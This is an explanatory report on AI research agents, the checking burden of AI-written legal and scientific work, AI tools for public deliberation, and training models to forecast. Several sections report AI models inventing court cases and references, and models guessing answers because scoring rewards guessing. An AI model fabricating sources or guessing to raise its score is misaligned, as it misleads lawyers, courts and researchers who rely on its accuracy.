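The older assistants have meanwhile become more like agents. In an October 2025 talk, published by Elicit as *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, Elicit's chief executive said that the product now plans which sources to search and how to extract and combine the data. The research institute Ai2, which developed OpenScholar with the University of Washington, is extending that work with a system that searches in several steps, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

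### How much of the wait was build lag?

Google and OpenAI built their research agents differently, but both could start in early 2024. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro that February and launched its agent ten months later. Fulford said in late February 2025 that OpenAI's project had begun about a year earlier, when "we finally had models, or a way of training models" that could handle such tasks. So of the 38 months between WebGPT and OpenAI's deep research, about 26 were a wait for better models and at most 12 were build lag.

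Even in those 12 months, OpenAI worked largely on the model. Tobin called high-quality training data one of the hidden keys to the project's success. If the retrained model counts as a new one, OpenAI's build lag was close to zero, because the product came out before o3 did. Outside programmers could not have shortened the wait, since they had neither the model nor OpenAI's way of training it. Google's ten months are a clearer case of build lag. But Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro during 2024, so the version in the product may have been better than the one announced in February.

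Simpler research tools had a longer build lag. WebGPT could write short answers with references in December 2021, and Microsoft began to offer a chatbot with web search and source links 14 months later, in February 2023. For questions about scientific papers, PaperQA2's results suggest that models became good enough with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, or perhaps with the first GPT-4 that March. OpenScholar's free public demo followed in November 2024, so the build lag was 12 to 20 months.

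Some people might also have found a rough research agent useful in 2023. Tobin's experience at his start-up suggests that it would often have failed, but nobody seems to have published a test of a later research scaffold on the original GPT-4. If such an agent would have been good enough, the wait for a capable model after WebGPT was only 15 months, and the build lag until Google's launch was 21 months.

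## Why do professionals still have to check AI research by hand?

A research agent can finish a long report in minutes, but a lawyer or doctor who wants to rely on it must first check that it is right. The time and money spent checking can cancel out the time the tool saved. Software can spot some errors within seconds, but others take experts about as long to find as doing the research themselves would have taken.

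### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example in a legal brief | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The cited case does not exist | A database lookup |
| Real source misdescribed | The case exists, but the quotation is made up, or a higher court has overturned the decision | Software with access to the full text and to later decisions |
| Claim the source does not support | The case is real and still valid, but it decided a different point | Someone who reads the case |
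| Important source left out | The brief misses the leading case against the client | Someone who knows the field or repeats the search |

Invented sources are the easiest errors to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that lets developers check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million others and flags any it can't find. The service opened only in 2024, but better models would not have made it available sooner, because it needs no AI.

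For decades, lawyers have used citators to check whether later courts have overturned a decision, but these tools come with paid research subscriptions. Free Law Project is still building a free one.

A real, current case may still not support the claim it is cited for. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that a legal claim needs a source that exists, applies in the right jurisdiction, is current, has the status the AI system gives it and supports the statement. For example, a blog post or a judge's dissent can't support the same claims as a statute.

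Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is nothing on the page to check. Hicks cites a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points their client had no need to give up. A reader who didn't know the case would probably notice nothing wrong.

### When does a tool save time?

With everything measured in hours, a tool pays if

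time saved > checking time + (chance of a missed error × cost of that error)

Suppose an analyst uses a research agent for a background memo that only a colleague will read. The agent saves three hours, and a quick look at the main sources takes 15 minutes. The analyst has a 10% chance of missing an error that would take an hour to fix. Checking and the expected time spent fixing errors add up to 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 hours, so the analyst still saves more than two and a half hours.

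Using AI to draft a court filing can take more time than it saves, once the risk of missed errors is included. Suppose a specialist lawyer could write a brief in five hours from cases they already know. An AI tool drafts it almost instantly but cites 20 cases that are new to the lawyer, who needs 15 minutes to read each, or five hours in total. One citation in ten is wrong, so the draft contains two bad ones on average. The lawyer overlooks one bad citation in 200, so the chance of a missed error is about 1%. If a missed error leads to penalties and lost work equivalent to 100 hours, that risk adds one hour on average, which brings the expected total to six hours with the tool, compared with five without it.

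Now suppose a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes. The expected time lost to a missed error falls from an hour to six minutes. But the lawyer doesn't know which citations are wrong, so they still have to read all 20 cases, and using the tool still takes six minutes longer than writing the brief alone.

Skipping the check would be worse. If one citation in 100 is wrong, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad one, and the expected loss is 18 hours. Without checking, the lawyer would roughly break even if one citation in 400 were wrong, and would save three hours if one in 1,000 were. AI accuracy can therefore improve for a long time with almost no benefit to this lawyer before the benefit suddenly grows.

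The numbers are invented, and the result depends on who uses the tool. A lawyer new to the subject would have had to read the cases anyway, so the tool could save them time from the start. (The example also leaves out the time needed to replace bad citations, which does fall as the model improves.)

### What has happened in court

In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited court opinions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers also had to write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that using AI was not improper in itself, but that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys", as LawNext reported in *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023).

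Specialised products that look up real cases before they answer should make such inventions rarer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested three of these products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, along with GPT-4, on more than 200 legal queries, and the answers were reviewed by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal products, so a lawyer using one of these products in 2024 still had to check the cited cases. These results are too old to show how well current products perform.

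More recent evidence comes from a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

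The total can only grow, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Charlotin had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He sells an automatic reference checker, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), so he has no commercial reason to understate the problem.

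The latest quarters are incomplete, however. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. It grew by 150 cases over the next six weeks but held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. Part of the fall from 435 to 376 may disappear as Charlotin adds more cases. But lawyers' use of AI has been growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (students working at law firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people are using AI and courts are finding fewer fake citations, each use has probably become safer.

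Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". That may be partly because lawyers check their work, but the effort of checking limits the tools' value. The database includes only lawyers who didn't check or whose checks failed.

A falling count could also hide a change in the kind of error. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, typically fake citations. Courts are probably less likely to notice a real case that doesn't support the argument. A citation lookup also can't catch false statements of law. In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements in place, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

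Lawyers can also pick up an invented case from an ordinary web search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI answer among the search results. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Invented references in papers and reports

Researchers and consultants have had the same problem. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the largest study so far, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some titles matched nothing even before language models came into use, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the increase above that earlier level as invented. By August 2025, invented references made up 0.27% of references in a sample of journal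 articles, mostly biomedical, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of working papers in the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections in the study gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

These references were spread thinly over many papers, which suggests that authors accept a list of mostly real references without looking each one up. Rates were much higher in computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

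Existing review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them got past the moderators of arXiv, a large site for preprints (papers not yet through peer review), although the moderators don't aim to audit reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Looking up a title takes seconds, so the effort of checking can't fully explain why so many get through. Scientists also have less reason to check than lawyers do, because the consequences of an invented reference are usually far milder for them.

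Consultancies have more to lose from such errors because clients pay them to be careful. In June 2026, Hale reported in TechRadar that a prominent KPMG publication about AI contained many hallucinations. The AI-detection company GPTZero warned at the time that invented citations were increasing.

### How often do models guess?

A model that admits what it doesn't know could spare its users some checking. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for the company Artificial Analysis. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and records whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. The company's "hallucination rate" is

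wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

At maximum effort, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates leave out every question a model answered correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that it gets 59% of facts wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, which is less than 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score implies that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Someone who checks every answer may prefer Opus 5.5 because it gives more correct ones, but Carbon is better for someone who can't check,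 since it is wrong much less often.

The test doesn't measure citation errors either. It covers what a model can recall, but a research tool usually works from documents it finds. A model that rarely guesses may still misread a court judgment or attach a claim to the wrong paper.

How developers score models affects how often the models guess. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses none, guessing never lowers the score. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that on a revised version in fall 2026, the leading models gave several times as many correct answers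 as wrong ones. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so comparing the two results probably understates the progress.

### Do the remedies cut checking time?

A model that declines to answer avoids errors, but the user still needs the missing information. *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. If a tool declined to provide half of the lawyer's 20 citations, the lawyer would have half as many to check but would have to find the other ten cases or do without them.

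Automatic citation checks can find nearly all invented cases if the database is complete. But they save little time if the lawyer has to read the cases anyway, since the lawyer will notice that a case is missing when trying to open it. The checks also raise false alarms. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 4.9% of references failed the first lookup, many times the share that turned out to be invented. Real references often failed because the software had misread the title or the source was not an academic work.

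Builders can also compare several models' answers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models agreed on a citation. This filter takes little effort, but it discards real sources that only one model found, which may include an obscure but important paper.

Linked quotations, which show the passage behind each claim, could save the most time. Cutting the check from 15 minutes to five for each of the lawyer's 20 cases would save three hours and 20 minutes, while making the model ten times more accurate would save 54 minutes. But a quotation can mislead out of context, for instance if it comes from a dissent, and the link may fail. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes an audit of 1,826 citations that the AI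 search product Perplexity gave for facts about technology companies. For 34.7% of the citations, the page would not open or contained none of the cited figures. The questions were narrow, so the rate may not apply to legal or medical research.

A second model can do the most time-consuming part of the check, which is reading each source and judging whether it supports the claim. But the second model makes mistakes too, so the user again has to decide whether to trust it.

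These studies provide good evidence that the remedies reduce some kinds of error. None of them timed professionals checking the same work with and without an aid, so how much time the remedies save is still a guess.

An AI tool can do harm if people overestimate what it does. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that invented legal authorities had appeared in eight court filings. The lawyer who used the AI platform wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations.

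### What the rules require

Professional rules make the consequences of a missed error worse without making errors easier to find. Brinsa notes that California's State Bar expects lawyers to understand the limits of the AI they use and leaves them responsible for verifying its output. The rules also prevent a lawyer from setting the formula's checking time to zero, even when a tool is so accurate that skipping the check would be beneficial on average.

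A lawyer's duty to check citations doesn't depend on how an error arose. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal, State v. Smith. The lawyer denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief and could not explain the citations, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The court did not establish where they came from, but it struck them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. Even a model with a very low error rate would therefore not save a firm the hours its lawyers spend on checking unless courts also accepted an automatic check in place of a lawyer's own.

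## Why have AI tools for public deliberation stayed mostly in trials?

In public deliberation, people who may disagree discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age, weigh the reasons and tell officials their conclusions. Language models can help by drafting a statement that most of a group would accept, or by summarising thousands of comments. Nobody can score the result against a right answer, and the result changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it.

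### How the Habermas Machine works

The most carefully tested tool is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes a group of about five people 15 minutes per question:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
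2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts. The participants then rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
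6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule can compare drafts in pairs. If three of the five people would rank draft A above B, and four would rank it above C, A wins. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote, because a model that writes dozens of drafts will produce many near-copies.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The drafting and predicting models were both versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, further trained on participants' ratings and rankings. The trained Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much newer and larger model, when the team gave Gemini only a prompt.

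### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the team formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Mediators got training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine can outperform a skilled mediator. It is much faster, though, taking seconds instead of several minutes.

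The team also measured whether discussion brought people closer together, using an index that subtracts the percentage of group members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 60 − 40 = 20. The index rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

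Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. The group statement therefore seems to have mattered, but a machine may not have to write it, since views converged about as much in the rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement.

Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. According to the team's analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the statements did not just reflect the majority's views, which is a risk when a machine seeks agreement. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

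In April and May 2023, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. (All the experiments together had 5,734 participants, a figure that a 2026 OECD report mistakenly gives for the assembly alone.) Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Real citizens' assemblies normally have expert witnesses and a fact-finding stage, but this one had neither. The machine doesn't check facts, so if participants are misinformed, their group statement may be inaccurate.

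### Polis and Sensemaker

In the other main design, people vote on short statements instead of writing a paragraph. In Polis, an open-source platform, anyone can submit a statement, and the others agree, disagree or pass. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

Suppose 800 people fall into one group and 200 into another. A new stadium has the support of 90% of the larger group but only 20% of the smaller one, while a new bus route has the support of 70% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one. In a simple vote, the stadium would get 76% support and the bus route 71%, but Polis would show the bus route as common ground.

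Polis doesn't need a language model, because it works from the votes and not from what the statements mean. As a result, it can't explain people's reasons or turn 4,000 statements into a readable report. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, does this with Google's Gemini models, which sort statements into topics and describe where people agree and disagree.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that such tools speed up the mediator's work but not the participants', who still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Voting takes much less effort than writing opinions and critiques, which helps explain why the largest exercises have used Polis.

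### Who has used these tools, and what followed

Taiwan was an early user of Polis. In 2015, vTaiwan, a project that volunteers ran with the government, used it to consult the public on rules for Uber. The government drew on the points of agreement when it regulated the service, although no law obliged it to.

The organisers of the exercises below did not have to follow the results either.

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Organisers | Use of the results |
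|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 2023 | About 1,000 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Training an experimental model |
| Habermas Machine assembly | April–May 2023 | 200 | Google DeepMind, with the Sortition Foundation | Research |
| What Could BG Be? | Early 2025 | Nearly 8,000 | Warren County, Kentucky, with Jigsaw and others | A 25-year plan |
| Engaged California: fire recovery | March–August 2025 | Over 2,500 comments | State of California | A recovery action plan |
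| Engaged California: state employees | July 2025 | Over 1,450 | State of California | Changes in state government |
| We the People | From September 2025 | About 2,500 | Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute | A national discussion |
| Engaged California: AI | May–July 2026 | Open to all residents | State of California | Advice on AI policy |

In Collective Constitutional AI, a sample of Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a test model on the results and later added one principle, about respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI, according to *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025).

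Bowling Green, the main city in Warren County, held the best-known American trial. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that residents submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes over 33 days. Turnout was about 5% of the area's population of 150,000. PBS puts it at 10%, but that is a share of the city's residents alone, and the website was open to anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county.

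Planners then had to translate the results into the goals and categories of a formal plan. According to MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025), the "real test" is whether the government acts on the results.

California has gone furthest towards making such exercises permanent. State employees offered over 2,500 ideas, which researchers and a language model sorted into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. A column in the San Francisco Chronicle says the state is already acting on some of the ideas, such as sharing data between agencies and hiring faster. Participants in the latest round, on AI, strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions". The report came out in October, less than three months before Governor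 Gavin Newsom leaves office.

Community Notes, on the social network X, works differently because people's ratings automatically determine which notes are published. Users write notes that add context to posts, and X displays a note if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In July 2025, X began a trial that let AI programs write notes under the same rule. X can make such a rule for its own website, and a misleading note is easier to undo than a bad law.

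### Do officials have a reason to use them?

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a survey of 50 cases from 22 countries, lists the weak link between consultations and decisions among the problems that AI can't solve. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. The Good Lobby's *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government?* (2026) similarly criticizes the European Union for having many consultation websites but often no guarantee that the answers affect a decision.

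*AB 2103* (text from GovBuddy, 2026), a California law approved in September 2026, partly addresses this. It establishes Engaged California as a permanent programme from January 2027. The office that runs the programme must report each year on whether the state implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped, but no agency has to adopt any recommendation. A new round also needs funding from the legislature or another state body, unless the governor has declared an emergency.

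The lack of a legal duty can't be the whole explanation, because governments hold many consultations whose results they are free to ignore. The UK runs about 600 a year, according to the OECD, and one with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. Officials have good reason to want a tool that summarises responses, whether or not they follow the public's advice. The government's AI team built one called Consult and tested it in 2025 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It sped up the analysts' review but had trouble spotting missing themes.

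The OECD reports an estimate that Consult could save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if every consultation used it. That comes to £267 per hour saved, far more than an analyst's wage, so either most of the saving comes from something other than staff time or the two figures are inconsistent.

Officials have less reason to want a tool that helps the public agree on a recommendation, because they may then have to explain why they rejected the recommendation. The OECD's cases fit this explanation. Tools for summarising, translating and answering questions were the most common, while the OECD describes deliberation as a field of experiments.

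Some officials see a benefit. Doug Gorman, who heads Warren County's government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting attracts 23 people and "20 of them aren't happy". But the idea for the pilot came from the builders, Jigsaw and the Polis team, who proposed it to a local consultancy, according to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*.

Public deliberation is also rare without AI. Snohomish County, Washington, became the largest US jurisdiction to have held a civic assembly when 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss their local government's use of AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. If hardly any governments hold assemblies, tools that improve them have few buyers.

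### Whose views do the results represent?

People who choose to take part may differ from those who don't. The 1,450 California employees who took part were about 0.6% of the state's workforce of 247,000. The California Office of Data and Innovation explains in *How we used AI* that it dropped plans to rank the employees' ideas because the data could not support a ranking. The decision was sensible, but it meant officials received a set of themes and not a list of priorities.

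Random selection is a well-established remedy. We the People recruited five people from every congressional district, and California planned video discussions among a random, representative group for its round on AI. But random selection costs more than an open website. The organisers of a 2024 assembly on youth homelessness in Oregon sent 12,500 invitations to fill 30 places, according to the OECD.

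Manipulation is a harder problem because AI reduces the effort it takes. One person could submit thousands of plausible comments under different names, and better models would make the fakes harder to recognise. OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that such manipulation could distort results. Checking participants' identities would help, but might discourage people who don't want the government to know their views.

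These are good reasons not to treat an online vote as a referendum, but they give less reason to prefer a town hall meeting, because the 23 people who turn up aren't representative either.

### Procurement, skills and evidence

Public bodies often lack staff who can run or judge AI tools, especially at the local level. The OECD warns that they may then outsource the work, which costs more and can tie them to one supplier. Polis and Consult are both open source, so software prices are probably not the main obstacle, but a town still needs someone to run the software, remove abusive posts and check the summary. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the delay comes from procurement.

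Officials may also hesitate because the best evidence comes from experiments with groups of five. Tessler and colleagues (2026) expect that larger groups might get bland statements, and note that people would struggle to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that the model had made up. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The model would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters, so that people could check each stage. Nobody has yet shown that this works with a real public.

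Evidence from use is weaker still. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says that Sensemaker saved 28 days of work on average and that 83% of local residents surveyed expected the AI report to lead to a better plan. Google sells the underlying models, and residents' expectations don't show whether the plan improved. Testing that would require comparing similar towns with and without the tool several years later.

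### Is the caution justified?

The OECD found that 32 of the 50 cases it examined were pilots or one-off projects. It considers this gradual approach valuable because failures happen early and do less damage. In one large failure, Dutch authorities using a skewed algorithm wrongly accused 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and the government fell after the scandal.

Some critics object to the aim of these tools as well as their risks. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason without being steered towards agreement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that users of the Habermas Machine can't interact directly with one another. If deliberation is partly meant to build trust between opponents, a well-written statement is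 a poor substitute for meeting them. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record several views, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* focuses more on summaries, which determine what officials see. It argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to the original comments and contest how it represents them.

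But the OECD also lists the risks of doing nothing. Governments may consult fewer people, or cancel a consultation because they can't afford to read the replies. Deliberation without AI can also be extremely slow. New rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States took 20 years of public consultation and revision (Tessler et al., 2026).

Caution is most justified for tools that write a group's conclusion, because an error could misstate what the public wants. It is less justified for tools that sort comments, because officials can read a sample themselves, compare it with the summary and go back to manual analysis if the tool performs badly. A government that waits for proof that AI improves democracy before trying a comment-sorting tool is probably moving too slowly.

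### How long are the two lags?

The build lag for summaries was short. Researchers were using language models to summarise public deliberation by 2023. In 2024, the city council in Cambridge, England, used a commercial tool to analyse residents' comments on design guidelines for the city's northern neighbourhoods, and council staff estimated that the tool halved the time they needed. This was at most 21 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Jigsaw's Sensemaker had its first public pilot a few months later.

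The Habermas Machine's build lag is harder to measure. DeepMind published Chinchilla in March 2022 and held the virtual assembly 13 months later, after training the model further. If the retrained model counts as a new one, a working research system followed it almost immediately. But a usable tool is one that a town could run without the researchers' help, and no such version seems to be in general use. By that standard, the build lag has lasted more than three and a half years so far.

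The uptake lag is longer for most of these tools, and for many it has not ended. In December 2026, 21 months after Bowling Green's residents finished voting, Sensemaker was still used mainly in separate projects. California's permanent programme, if the legislature funds it, will come about 22 months after its first round. Summarising tools may already be routine in some councils, since they fit into work that staff do anyway.

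Polis has been in trials the longest. Bowling Green used it in 2018, when over 2,000 people cast nearly 250,000 votes, according to *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*. The city's second exercise, seven years later, was still a pilot. Polis could find common ground without a language model throughout that time, so better models alone are unlikely to make its use routine.

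## Which tools are held back by missing data?

The makers of deliberation tools can measure whether people approve of a statement, but not whether it is right. Builders of other epistemic tools often have the same problem. They need ground truth both to train a system, because training has to reward some outputs over others, and to find out whether a change improved the system.

Measuring an improvement can take a lot of data. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the ten best bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, but the confidence interval around each average was about 8.5 points wide. The tournament had 297 scored questions. Narrowing the interval to 2 points would take more than 5,000, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Eleven bots that used the same model with different search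 tools scored so close together that the differences could have been chance. Running two versions of a system on the same questions helps, because hard questions lower both scores, but Metaculus notes that bot makers often lack the software for such comparisons.

### How quickly can someone score the answer?

| Use | What shows whether an output is right | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code and formal proofs | Automatic tests or a proof checker | Seconds or minutes, almost free |
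| Short-term forecasts | The event | Days to months, almost free |
| Literature synthesis | Experts who read the sources and look for gaps | Hours of expert time per report |
| Long-term forecasts | The event | Years or decades |
| Advice on decisions | The result of the chosen option, but not of the others | Often years, and incomplete |
| Conceptual and philosophical work | No agreed test | Unknown |

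Forethought thinks coding agents are so good partly because developers can easily find out what works. They can run tests as often as they like, though a program that passes them may still not do what the user wanted.

Advice on decisions is hard to score even after the result is known. If a charity follows a tool's advice to fund a clinic and the clinic does well, nobody learns whether the school the charity turned down would have done better. In conceptual work, such as deciding what it means for a mind to be conscious, experts may still disagree after centuries.

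### Training on events that have already happened

Short-term forecasting is the best test of whether data is the bottleneck, because researchers have trained models on known outcomes and measured how much they improved. They can use past events, provided these happened after the model's original training data ends.

People don't have to write the questions either. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) generated questions from news articles and used a language model with access to later news to record the outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generated about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles and kept 52,183. The training set cost about $2,200, or four cents a question. Filtering was essential because over 40% of the questions initially selected contained the answer. A model trained on unfiltered questions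 became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the wording.

Outcomes are also a noisy guide to the quality of a forecast. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a model makes two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so the overconfident forecast looks better. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.49 and 0.81. The 70% forecast has the lower error on average, 0.21 against 0.25, but it has the higher error seven times out of ten. Training therefore needs many questions and must account for the size of the difference between the errors.

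A popular training method, group relative policy optimization, removes much of that information. It compares several forecasts of the same question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of the rewards. With two forecasts, every win then counts equally, whatever its margin, so the model in the example would learn to prefer 90%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39.3% of its model's forecasts fell in the top or bottom tenth of the scale with the standard method, compared with 7.9% without the division. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the division made probabilities less accurate. A builder who only counted correct picks would have missed this, because the model's favourite outcome came true about as often either way.

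### Do the trained models beat frontier models?

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) describes an early attempt that improved the accuracy of two 14-billion-parameter models by 7 to 10%, bringing them level with GPT-4o. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic later trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

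| Trained model | Training questions | Before | After | Model without forecasting training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, by Turtel and colleagues | 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | o1: 0.202 |
| Foresight-32B, by Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, by Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |
| gpt-oss-120b, by Mantic | About 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: slightly below 45.8 |

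Scores are comparable only within a row. The top three rows give Brier scores, where lower is better. But Ye and colleagues add up the errors over every possible answer, so a forecast that divides the probability evenly among the answers scores 0.771. On Mantic's scale, higher is better and 100 is perfect.

Training clearly improved all four models, but none has been clearly shown to beat the best general models of its time. The 0.190 in the top row is the score of seven combined forecasts. Another version scored 0.192, and its advantage over o1 was not statistically significant. The paper behind Foresight-32B doesn't compare it with any leading commercial model. *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*, published by its maker, Lightning Rod Labs, claims that it beat every other language model in a live test with a Brier score of 0.199, but the market did better,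 at 0.170. OpenForecaster, which Chandak and colleagues trained, has only 8 billion parameters and rivalled much larger models on the team's own test. On Metaculus questions, gpt-oss-120b did much better than OpenForecaster, even without Mantic's training.

A lead over a frontier model can also mean very little. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its small model beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both, and the market scored 0.189. The stronger result is that the small model cost about 1 cent per question, compared with 24 cents for Opus 4.5.

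Current information mattered more than training in Mantic's experiment. Training added 7 points when the model had Mantic's research and forecasting tools, but only 3 when it didn't. Without the tools, the trained model never reached the score of the untrained model with them. Halawi's team got a similar result with GPT-4.

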